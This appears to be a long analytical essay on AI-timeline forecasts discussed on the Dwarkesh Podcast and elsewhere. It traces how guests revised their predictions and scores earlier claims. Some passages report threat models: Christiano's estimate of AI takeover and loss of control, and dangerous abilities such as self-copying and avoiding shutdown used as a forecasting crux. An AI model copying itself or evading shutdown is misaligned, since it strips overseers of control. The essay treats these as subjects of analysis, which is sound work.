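Alexander had another reason to trust Kokotajlo, who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left the company, although he thought refusing would cost him millions of dollars in shares. His refusal is good evidence that he believes what he says, but it isn't evidence that he is right about 2027.

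Other guests draw on practical experience that their companies have little reason to publish. In the September 2026 conversation with John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, Patel kept asking whether a model's everyday work should feed back into its training. According to a Chinese news report by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, O'Neill answered that after several hundred small updates, a model starts to lose general abilities, whether the company uses ordinary fine-tuning or on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the weights less, but it also adds little new knowledge for the same reason.

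This is a problem for Patel's preferred way of teaching models on the job, a form of on-policy distillation. If O'Neill is right, a model that updated itself once a day might begin to lose its other skills within a year or two.

Guests also sometimes admit how little they know. A week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Patel wondered whether 10,000 agents working together had wasted much of their effort. Noam Brown replied that "we don't have very good science" on using so many agents at once. This matters for forecasts based on that result, because the benefit of adding more agents depends on how much of their work is wasted.

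### Other people's objections

Patel once asked Amodei why models that have read almost everything don't make discoveries by connecting what they know. His example was someone who noticed that magnesium deficiency affects the brain in a way that resembles a migraine, and so found that magnesium supplements help many sufferers. Alexander had responded to the question, and Patel discussed it with him in April 2025.

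Alexander said people can't do this either. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", but few notice that all four come from an old root meaning luck until they read it in a dictionary. Patel disagreed and cited David Anthony, who saw that languages across India and Europe share words for "wheel", "cart" and "horse", and concluded that they descend from the language of a single group. Genetic evidence for such a group came about a decade later.

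Alexander then changed his argument. He said Anthony was a genius who had thought about the problem for years, had good instincts about what to try and eventually got lucky. An AI agent might do something similar by comparing words and writing down the ones that sound alike, but for now it would have too many combinations to check. A vocabulary of 100,000 words has about five billion pairs.

Alexander's position improved. He started by denying that people have an advantage, and in an essay he could have stopped at the dictionary. Instead, he ended by identifying the advantage as a better sense of where to look, and researchers can test whether AI is acquiring that.

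### Following up

Two weeks later Patel told Erdil and Besiroglu that the models were "almost there". Erdil answered that he couldn't ask Claude to pick up a cup. Patel reminded him that they were discussing remote work, so Erdil had to find an example that wasn't a physical task.

Patel later suggested that AI had already shown it could pursue long-term goals when it won at the strategy game StarCraft. Erdil agreed but said the game was a very narrow environment. He compared the StarCraft program to software that reacts to one particular kind of image, which doesn't bring general perception much closer.

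So Erdil meant that AI's agency didn't carry over to new settings. StarCraft would have refuted a claim that AI had no agency at all, but not this one. This explains why Besiroglu proposed an unfamiliar video game as a test, and why success at a familiar one wouldn't have changed his mind.

Follow-ups also let guests correct the host. Patel summed up Erdil's forecast as "agentic computer use" by the end of 2026. Besiroglu pointed out that Erdil had only said an AI would be able to book a flight, which is very different.

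Patel misstates even views he knows well. When he interviewed Kokotajlo and Erdil together in November 2026, he introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI will probably kill us all within a few years, and Kokotajlo had to explain that he expects people to lose control of AI unless companies slow down a lot. Having the guest there to clarify his view doesn't always help, though, as when Patel and Sutton used "imitation" in different senses.

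### Figures from memory

Speakers often get details wrong or can't remember them. Alexander told Patel that in the scenario, AI makes algorithms improve five times faster by about March 2027, but the published figure is four. He also cited surveys by the researcher Katja Grace, in which experts expected AI to need five or ten more years for things it did within months. He wasn't sure whether the survey was from 2022 or 2023, or whether the model that surprised the experts was GPT-3 or GPT-4. His general point may well be right, but a listener would have to find the surveys to check it.

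Kokotajlo thought models weren't making discoveries partly because hardly anyone had built the software to help them. Patel said he thought Google DeepMind had tried. Kokotajlo said "Maybe" and went on to his next reason. A reviewer reading the same claim in a paper would probably have asked about DeepMind's attempt.

Patel told his guests about lunch with a senior AI researcher, whom he didn't name, who said AI saved him four to eight hours a week on work he knew well and about 24 on unfamiliar work. Kokotajlo found this plausible because people doing unfamiliar work spend much of their time looking things up. The figures are a clue to where AI helps most, but they are one person's guess about his own time.

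A host can settle some kinds of disagreement much more easily than others. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI risk debates on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts disagreements into those about definitions, facts, causes and moral premises. Patel needed only a few minutes to find out what Erdil meant by agency, but more questions could not have established how much AI speeds up research, because in April 2025 nobody had measured it well.

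### Stories and speeches

Long interviews favour people who are good at telling stories. Alexander said *AI 2027* was meant to make AGI in 2027 "feel earned", as a good plot does, and that this was easy compared with being right. Although he had been thinking about AI for over a decade, reading the scenario made the subject much more concrete for him.

Each detail that makes a scenario more vivid also makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has only about a 35% chance of happening. Erdil and Besiroglu's case is harder to dramatize because it consists largely of abilities that AI lacks and industries that have to change.

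Sometimes the guest mainly has a message to deliver. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, wrote that the episode was more than usual a chance for Christiano to explain his views and issue an urgent warning. Christiano had already given three lectures with the same message. Mowshowitz thought Christiano's speech was excellent and urged people to listen to all of it. By then Patel also expected superintelligence by 2030, so he probably had less reason to look for weaknesses in Christiano's argument than in Alexander and Kokotajlo's.

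### Guests, investors and sponsors

Patel decides who takes part, and he often chooses people he knows. He called the September 2026 conversation a debate about how close AI is to improving itself, and described the guests as some of the most insightful researchers he knew at "openish" companies. According to 张, the three thought that AI might make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years and might surpass the best human experts in three to five. They disagreed about what might go wrong. Their similar dates aren't good evidence of what the whole field thinks. Sutton or Narayanan would have given very different reasons, and probably wouldn't have accepted the question as Patel put it.

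When readers criticised Patel's essay on self-improving AI, he answered some of their comments in an episode with his general manager, Max Farrens. Some of the objections were strong. But Farrens had helped write many of the answers, so he was in a poor position to challenge them, and none of the critics were there to follow up.

Many guests also work for companies that gain when people expect AI to improve quickly, which is a reason to be more cautious about some of their claims than others. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's notes on Christiano's November episode, he wants AI companies to stop making algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A pause would cost OpenAI money, and he had joined its board, so it is hard to dismiss his proposal as marketing.

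Patel discloses his investment in Mechanize, but listeners still have to work out which way it might push him. The company aims to automate all work, which could give its founders a reason to promise quick results, but they forecast around 2040 and 2045. Those later dates also suit a start-up, because a business founded in 2025 would have very little time to make money if an existing AI company were going to automate everything in 2027. Erdil and Besiroglu may also have founded Mechanize because they already believed in the later dates.

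Sponsors have interests too. Scale AI, which sells training data to AI companies, sponsored both of the main April 2025 episodes. The September 2026 interview with Noam Brown carried an ad for xAI's Grok Bot, the agent that does chores for Patel's team. Patel had been arguing for over a year that AI can't learn an employer's preferences on the job, but in the ad he says that Grok Bot "has learned all of our specs and preferences", so that his team no longer has to describe the task each time.

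The two statements may be compatible. According to the Grok Bot ad in the previous week's episode, the agent uses a file, so "learned" may only mean that it keeps notes, though few listeners would guess that. Patel doesn't count keeping notes as learning in the full sense.

### Putting rivals together

Having people argue with each other directly can avoid some of these problems. In a sponsor's message from September 2026, Patel announced that the trading firm Jane Street would hold a panel on the intelligence explosion in San Francisco that October. The speakers were to be Kokotajlo, Erdil, Ryan Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of Epoch AI, with Jane Street's Ron Minsky as host. The firm had held a debate on the same topic in 2011 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson.

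As of early December, there seems to be no public recording, transcript or account of the new panel, so it isn't clear whether it took place. Jane Street's message in Patel's late November episode advertises a different event. Kokotajlo and Erdil talked to each other in that episode, but Greenblatt and Sevilla weren't there.

In an earlier podcast, described in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil and a colleague at Epoch AI debated when economic growth in the United States would exceed 5% a year. Agreeing on this question in advance removed the confusion over what AGI means. They still reached substantially different conclusions, because they gave different weight to historical patterns and to particular advances in AI.

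### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a careful attempt to make opponents learn from each other. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

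The sceptical group consisted mainly of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and the concerned group of experts on AI or its risks. For eight weeks both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100 as much as possible.

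| Median | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

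The forecasts hardly moved, and the arguments don't fully explain the small changes. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem either. That is discouraging for a podcast meant to convey each side's arguments to the other. The groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group was more willing to rely on them, and pointed out that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

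Their best crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

The institute's own illustration of a fairly informative crux shows why the effect is so small. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. They think there is a 20% chance of some reassuring development, which would lower their estimate to 6.2%. Without it, they would raise the estimate to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal the present estimate:

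0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If someone expected the answer to lower their estimate on average, they would already have a reason to lower it. So a surprising answer to a single question can change one person's mind dramatically, but two opponents can't both expect the answer to bring them much closer together unless they already disagree less than they seem to.

The study also found that AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its abilities were weak cruxes. Patel often asks about both, but he mostly wants to know when AGI will arrive, while the institute asked about catastrophe. Besiroglu's $500 billion in revenue might be a good crux for his question and a poor one for the institute's.

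The gap of 405 years in the last row looks more relevant to timelines, but the question behind it was vague, and the two groups may have understood it differently. One reader of the study asked whether AI would count as the main force if people still chose to follow advisers that represented their interests.

This method doesn't remove the problem of who takes part, either. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI-risk work, paid for the study, and its staff helped choose the concerned participants. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, whose subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

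Scientists seem to get more out of a disagreement when they run experiments with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% said they had changed their views to some extent, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One said people don't change their minds much and "just open them a little wider".

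All 29 scholars came from projects that were finished or nearly finished, so the survey probably makes the method look better than it is. Tetlock also worked on the AI study and has long promoted such collaborations. Still, the scholars had an advantage over anyone arguing about AGI, because they could design an experiment together and see the result. The participants in the AI study will have to wait until 2030 for most of their answers.

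Their peers' opinions may change their minds sooner. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether others in their own group would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is probably because people would assume that a colleague whose judgment they trust had learned something new.

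## Who changed position, and what moved them

Colleagues seem to have helped change Patel's mind. Less than a year after rejecting the main argument of *AI 2027*, he announced in a November 2026 essay that he expected superintelligence by 2030. He named debates "both on and off the podcast" among the causes. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, was one of the people who worked on the essay with him.

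### Patel's four positions

In April 2025 Patel had no settled view on an intelligence explosion, and he changed sides several times while preparing to interview Alexander and Kokotajlo. One reason for his doubt was that models had read almost everything but weren't making discoveries.

Two months later, in a June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel offered to bet at even odds that by 2028 AI could do his small firm's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. This would include finding receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. Douglas and Bricken had told him to expect this kind of agent by the end of 2026. He thought that was too soon, partly because a model might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, which makes training slow. There was also no supply of recorded computer use comparable to the text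 on the internet. He thought AI was about as far along with computer use in 2025 as it had been with language at GPT-2, which came out four years before GPT-4.

His other even-odds bet was that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. He saw no obvious way to add this ability to existing models, but he thought seven years was a long time, since GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier.

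Patel stressed that he was very uncertain about when AGI would arrive. The computing power used for training had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he thought limits on chips, electricity and money would end that growth by about 2030. After that, the chance of AGI arriving in any given year would fall sharply. He therefore considered superintelligence in 2028 plausible, but thought the world might still be fairly normal in the 2040s.

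In December 2025, Patel expected AGI "in the next decade or two", meaning AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He admitted that his bar had risen. He said that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It hadn't, so he concluded that jobs involve more than he had realised. He expected to raise his bar again by 2030, when AI companies would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars but models would still lack something important.

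Patel also considered the argument that companies only need to automate AI research, because the automated researchers would then work out how to make models learn on the job. He called this "super implausible". People had been trying to solve the problem for most of a century, and he didn't see how a system without a child's ability to learn could solve it.

By November 2026 he had accepted the argument. He thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and soon afterwards be at least as good as the best experts in every field. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. Superintelligence is a higher bar than the one he used in December, so his view changed by more than the dates suggest.

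Patel said the change happened in the previous three months. During that time he questioned Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill about self-improving AI, and a week later he asked Noam Brown what progress in mathematics implied for automated research. His essay relies mainly on that progress, METR's assessment and the companies' own figures.

Patel still holds his view of continual learning. In his replies to readers, he said that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful. But he no longer thinks AI needs those abilities to do AI research. The mathematical results are good evidence for his new position, because AI produced them without learning as a child does.

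Kokotajlo had made the same argument in a comment under the June 2025 essay, so Patel knew of it for 17 months before he accepted it. The results of 2026 removed his main reason for rejecting it.

### The guests' forecasts

The table lists guests' forecasts and what each guest was forecasting. An automated coder is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher is AI so good that the company would rather rely on AI alone for research than on the best human team without AI.

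| Guest | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Median 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated coder, if nobody slows AI down | Median November 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody slows AI down | 50% before 2029 |
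| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody slows AI down | Likely in 2027 |
| Erdil | April 2025 | AI that can do everything anyone does remotely | Around 2045 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Christiano | October 2023 | AI able to build a Dyson sphere | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows AI down | One in three within a year |
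| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that can work like an employee or intern | About ten years |

### The AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo pushed his forecast dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026, but his reasoning stayed the same. He told Rodriguez in 2025 that companies would automate AI research first, and that this would lead to AI that can learn flexibly on the job. He said much the same to Patel in November 2026.

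The later dates came partly from a correction to the team's model. According to 80,000 Hours, the first version left out the fact that improvements to AI get harder to find, and including it added one to two years. The correction was a good reason to change the forecast, but it doesn't mean AI was progressing more slowly.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept METR's time horizon on its fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four. He had also thought an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the requirement to one-year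 tasks.

The lower bar removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at four months per doubling. If the trend is steady, about a third of his change came from an impression of one model, and most of the rest came from measurements. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had also estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that real progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*. At that rate, an automated coder would arrive in 2028.

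By August the team had a method it liked better. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies, a figure they call uplift. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they extrapolated uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's estimates work out like this:

1. Uplift in August 2026 was 2, so uplift minus 1 was 1.
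2. An automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20, so uplift minus 1 has to reach 19.
3. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, which gives May 2028.

His overall median of November 2027 also took account of METR's time horizons, company revenue and the comparison with *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo was struck that the different methods gave similar dates. The agreement is less reassuring because he chose the inputs himself, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views.

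In April 2025, Lifland forecast a superhuman coder in 2030. He later pushed his forecast back two years and then brought it forward two years. His August median was January 2030 for a slightly easier milestone, so he was almost back where he had started.

The biggest change came less than three months later, after METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

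They called METR's report the biggest reason for the change. To produce new dates, they kept only the runs of their old model in which AI's effect had reached 1.7 by November. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. But the old model had given this effect less than a 4% chance, so it may be wrong in other ways, and they couldn't establish what had gone wrong with it. Their simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on the full model, mostly give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These are a better guide, although they too would move later if the acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range.

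### Erdil and Christiano

In 2025, Erdil expected all remote work to be automated by about 2045. Patel reports that Erdil's new median for "full automation" is 2040. That milestone might include physical work too, in which case Erdil's forecast moved by more than five years.

His view of the software-only intelligence explosion seems to have changed more. In April 2025, he gave a roughly 10% chance of a tenfold speed-up lasting at least a few months, sometime in the next decade. In November 2026, he gave a 10 to 20% chance of a more extreme event within three years.

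Christiano moved much further. In 2023 he gave a 15% chance that AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere by 2030, and he expected AI to be doing human jobs a couple of years before that point. Together these imply roughly a 15% chance of AI doing human jobs by 2028. Three years later he put the chance of superintelligence by November 2027 at twice that. Superintelligence is a harder milestone than doing human jobs, so the difference in milestones can't explain the increase.

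The shift also began before METR's study. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin quotes Christiano, who was working for the US government at the time, as saying in March that the world was "around the 90th percentile" of his timelines from 2019 and 2021. He seems to have meant that AI had progressed faster than in about 90% of the futures he had imagined. He no longer saw strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI arriving soon, and thought one to four years was consistent with existing trends.

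In his November interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano said the danger had gone from hypothetical to severe, even over the next 6 to 12 months. He put the risk of AI taking over within a year closer to 10% than 1%. He expected people would probably lose control at some point during a fast intelligence explosion. Slowing down then would be hard because the companies' security is weak, and someone could steal the system or the methods for building it. He also thought no single approach to controlling superintelligence had better than even odds of working, although AI might find a solution along the way. He therefore wants companies to pause their work on algorithms before the explosion starts.

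### Karpathy, Chollet and people who didn't move

Karpathy is the clearest case of someone changing his mind because of a new model. In October 2025 he told Patel that coding agents had been almost no help with nanochat. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared their effect on the profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake.

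Wiblin calls this a complete reversal, which is fair about coding agents. But Karpathy's forecast of a decade was for agents that could replace an employee, and his December statement is about programming, so he could still think such agents are years away. He has lost one reason for the longer timeline, though, because he had cited the agents' failure on nanochat as evidence that AI research would be hard to automate.

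Chollet also changed his position because of a model, bringing forward his date for AGI after o3 succeeded on his puzzles. He kept his main claim about method, and the result strengthened it, because he saw o3 as a different kind of system from the LLMs he had criticised.

Sutton still rejects LLMs as a starting point. He objects to how they learn, so high scores do little to change his mind. Nathan Lambert hasn't moved much either, although he accepts a lot of the evidence that moved others. In October 2026, Lambert wrote that top researchers expect AI to surpass them because they see how fast models are improving at engineering. He agrees that models are improving fast at engineering but thinks this will make good ideas more valuable, whereas Kokotajlo expects AI to supply the ideas as well.

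### When only the definition or the job has changed

Newspapers have made at least one change of mind look much larger than it was. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and others compared the most likely year from the original scenario with medians from the new model. Kokotajlo's median was already later than his most likely year when the scenario came out, so the comparison exaggerated the delay. Some reports also presented Lifland's settings, which the project's website showed by default, as Kokotajlo's view.

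The team also changed what its forecasts meant. Until August 2026, its members hadn't agreed on whether to forecast what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They then agreed to assume no deliberate slowdown. That change alone would give an earlier date for a forecaster who had been allowing for government intervention.

People can also push back their predicted date for AGI without changing their view of how far away it is. Someone who says "ten years" every January moves their date by a year each time. In January 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected strong AGI in July 2031, and a year later they expected it in November 2033. The date moved by 28 months, but the expected wait grew by only 16, from six and a half years to almost eight.

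New jobs make some changes of position harder to interpret. Erdil left Mechanize for Google DeepMind, where he may see evidence that outsiders don't but also has a stake in fast progress. His date moved earlier, which suits his employer, though it is still the latest in the table. Christiano had shortened his timeline by March, before he joined OpenAI's board.

### The swings of 2025 and 2026

The guests' changes were part of two wider swings in opinion, which Robert Wiblin reviewed for 80,000 Hours in January 2026. He said reasoning models had shortened people's timelines in early 2025, when many researchers hoped that training models on mathematics and code would make them better at everything else. By the second half of the year, researchers could see that this training hadn't taught models to book a flight or organise an event. Wiblin also reported that more than two thirds of the reasoning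 models' gains had come from letting them think for longer, which is expensive to repeat.

Epoch AI's benchmark index hardly reflected the swing in mood. Since April 2024, it had been rising about twice as fast as before, and GPT-5, which many people considered a flop, was right on that trend.

Wiblin later joked that this review might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published. Opinion had already shifted back, mainly because Claude Opus 4.5 could carry out substantial programming projects without supervision. Wiblin thought the models might have become good enough to be worth using, making steady progress look like a sudden jump.

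In his second review, from July, Wiblin recalled that a series of Patel's interviews had dominated discussion in the industry in October 2025. They suggested that AI wouldn't do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, gained continual learning or had some other major redesign. As far as he could tell, none of those obstacles had gone away when the agents took off two months later. He attributed their rise to more data and computing power, which had made errors rare enough for people to hand over well-specified tasks.

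If he is right, persuasive arguments may have helped move people's forecasts in the wrong direction, at least for programming, though the arguments could still be right about other jobs. Wiblin's only reason for moving his timeline later was that AI was still bad at messy work. He mentions a café in Stockholm whose AI manager started with $18,000 and had $2,000 left after two months.

Overall, the evidence of 2026 brought Wiblin's date forward by about a year. In January he would have been shocked to see AI research fully automated in 2027, but by July he could imagine it, and he found 2028 plausible. He also withdrew an earlier argument that AI was becoming too expensive as models took longer to think, after Redwood Research found that the cost of a successful task had stayed at around 3% of what a person would charge.

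### Whether people updated too late

In November many people revised their forecasts within days of METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the revisions but complained that many people were "fixing their failure to update previously". Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months, and he asked why anyone had needed METR's staff to confirm it.

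The complaint is a fair criticism of anyone who had ignored those reports, but less fair to Kokotajlo's team, which had used them in August. Anthropic's employees had estimated in April that AI made them about four times as fast. Kokotajlo estimated that it only doubled coding speed, partly because he expected them to exaggerate. It makes sense to discount a company's claims about itself, but to discount them less once outsiders with access to its data have also found that its progress has sped up.

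Mowshowitz also worried that some people had gone too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%. Several well-known people changing their forecasts at once doesn't make that outcome much more likely. Kokotajlo's team and Patel both relied on METR's report, and one of the team's former co-authors helped Patel write his essay, so their forecasts could easily be wrong for the same reasons.

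## How the predictions have fared

Most of the forecasts that people revised in 2026 are about future events, so it's too early to say who revised in the right direction. But the guests also made predictions for 2025 and 2026, and some of those deadlines have passed.

### From a remark to a forecast

Podcast guests seldom state an event, a date and a probability in one sentence. Scoring what they did say takes four steps:

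1. Find the exact words in the transcript, with any hedges.
2. Work out what event, date and probability the words commit the speaker to.
3. Choose a test, preferably before looking at the result.
4. Mark the prediction true, false, open or too vague.

The best-known prediction from these interviews, about taxes, was much more cautious in the interview than in Patel's later summary. In his June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel wrote that Douglas and Bricken expected an AI to handle his taxes by the end of 2026. But when Patel asked about May 2026 in the interview, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Douglas said it depended on whether anyone at an AI company cared. Patel objected that this wasn't a real prediction and asked for a probability. Douglas said he didn't think AI would do taxes "with a high degree of trust" by that date.

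Douglas said "Absolutely" when asked whether models would handle receipts for company expense reports by the end of 2026. On the full tax return, he again said that somebody had to care enough to work on it. The essay's version is not quite the forecast the pair made, so scoring them on it would be inaccurate. Their actual forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong, because if no model can do taxes in January 2027, they can say that nobody tried hard enough.

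When a forecast does come with a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters average these scores over many predictions. People get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. For example, someone who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.21 if they say so and 0.30 if they claim to be certain it will happen.

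Podcast guests rarely give a probability when they make a prediction. Patel asked whether a model would be able to add three effects to a photo in Photoshop by May 2026, and Douglas said "Totally". A failure would give his prediction a Brier score of 0.90 if "Totally" meant 95%, but 0.64 if it meant 80%.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) offers a practical way round this. In each of five areas, it gives AI about an 80% chance of doing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. If those odds are right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Somebody still has to judge the results. One of the easier tasks was to play Pokémon, or a game of similar difficulty, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, but it took about 112,000 steps, so whether it succeeded depends partly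 on whether speed counts.

### Fifteen predictions

The table gives the position in early December 2026. The marks are judgments, because hardly any of the speakers named a test.

| Speaker | Date | Prediction | Deadline | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | August 2023 | A model that in an hour's talk is "like a generally well educated human" "could happen" | August 2026 | Probably true |
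| Shane Legg | October 2023 | "a 50% chance that we have AGI by 2028" | End of 2028 | Open |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Models "basically smarter than most college graduates" | End of 2026 | Probably true, but loosely worded |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AI revenue not far from $100 billion a year, "maybe by 2026" | End of 2026 | True for the industry |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AI that is almost "a drop-in remote worker" | End of 2028 | Open |
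| François Chollet | June 2024 | More software engineers in five years than in 2024 | June 2029 | Open |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2025 | An agent can "kind of" organise a happy hour, "but unreliably" | End of 2025 | Too vague |
| Ege Erdil | April 2025 | An agent can book a flight | End of 2026 at the latest | True if one success is enough |
| Sholto Douglas | May 2025 | Agents do "close to a day's worth of work for a junior engineer" | May 2026 | True where the work is easy to check |
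| Sholto Douglas | May 2025 | An agent can add three effects to a photo in Photoshop | May 2026 | Unclear |
| Sholto Douglas | May 2025 | AI still can't do taxes "with a high degree of trust" | May 2026 | Probably true |
| Sholto Douglas | May 2025 | AI reliably handles receipts for company expense reports | End of 2026 | Open |
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | Even odds that AI can do his firm's taxes | End of 2028 | Open |
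| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that can work like an intern take about ten years | About 2035 | Open |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | AI can beat any video game on Steam | November 2027 | Open |

Nine of the fifteen predictions have deadlines before the end of 2026, and none of those nine has clearly failed. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because words such as "could", "almost" and "kind of" make failure hard to establish. Only Legg and Patel gave probabilities, and both said 50%. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so their scores can't be used to assess their judgment.

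Amodei's prediction, made in his interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, has probably held up. He said that only a deliberate slowdown for safety was likely to prevent it from coming true. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that Patel considers the prediction basically accurate. But its accuracy is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because Amodei had set a low bar. He suspected that models would also pass higher bars, such as taking over AI research, "within a few years", which is too vague to check.

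When Patel interviewed him again in 2026, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". A two-year margin on a forecast of two or three years would cover almost any result. He also admitted that he might not have predicted how much of the progress would be in code.

Legg's "by 2028" could mean the first day of the year or the last, but his joke to Patel about being called wrong in 2029 suggests the last. According to The Decoder, he now gives the same odds for "minimal AGI". This is close to his 2023 definition of AGI, so he hasn't made the forecast much easier to meet.

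### Aschenbrenner's straight lines

Aschenbrenner made the most detailed short-timeline case of 2024. He told Patel that the computing power used to train the largest systems had roughly tripled every year for almost a decade. GPT-4's cluster of chips had used roughly ten megawatts. He projected that, at the same rate, the largest cluster would need one gigawatt in 2026, ten in 2028 and a hundred in 2030, when it would cost a trillion dollars and use more than a fifth of American electricity production. His best guess was that "true AGI" would need the ten-gigawatt cluster.

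Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expected scaling to produce another jump of that size by 2027 or 2028. He also thought models could do much more if they learned to think for longer. GPT-4 could usefully think for a few hundred tokens, which he equated to about three minutes of human thought. A few million tokens would be more like several months. To use them, a model would have to learn to plan, criticise its own drafts and notice mistakes. He guessed this would take between six months and three years.

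That guess has held up well. OpenAI introduced reasoning models before the end of 2024, and the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 produced an average of 13 million tokens each.

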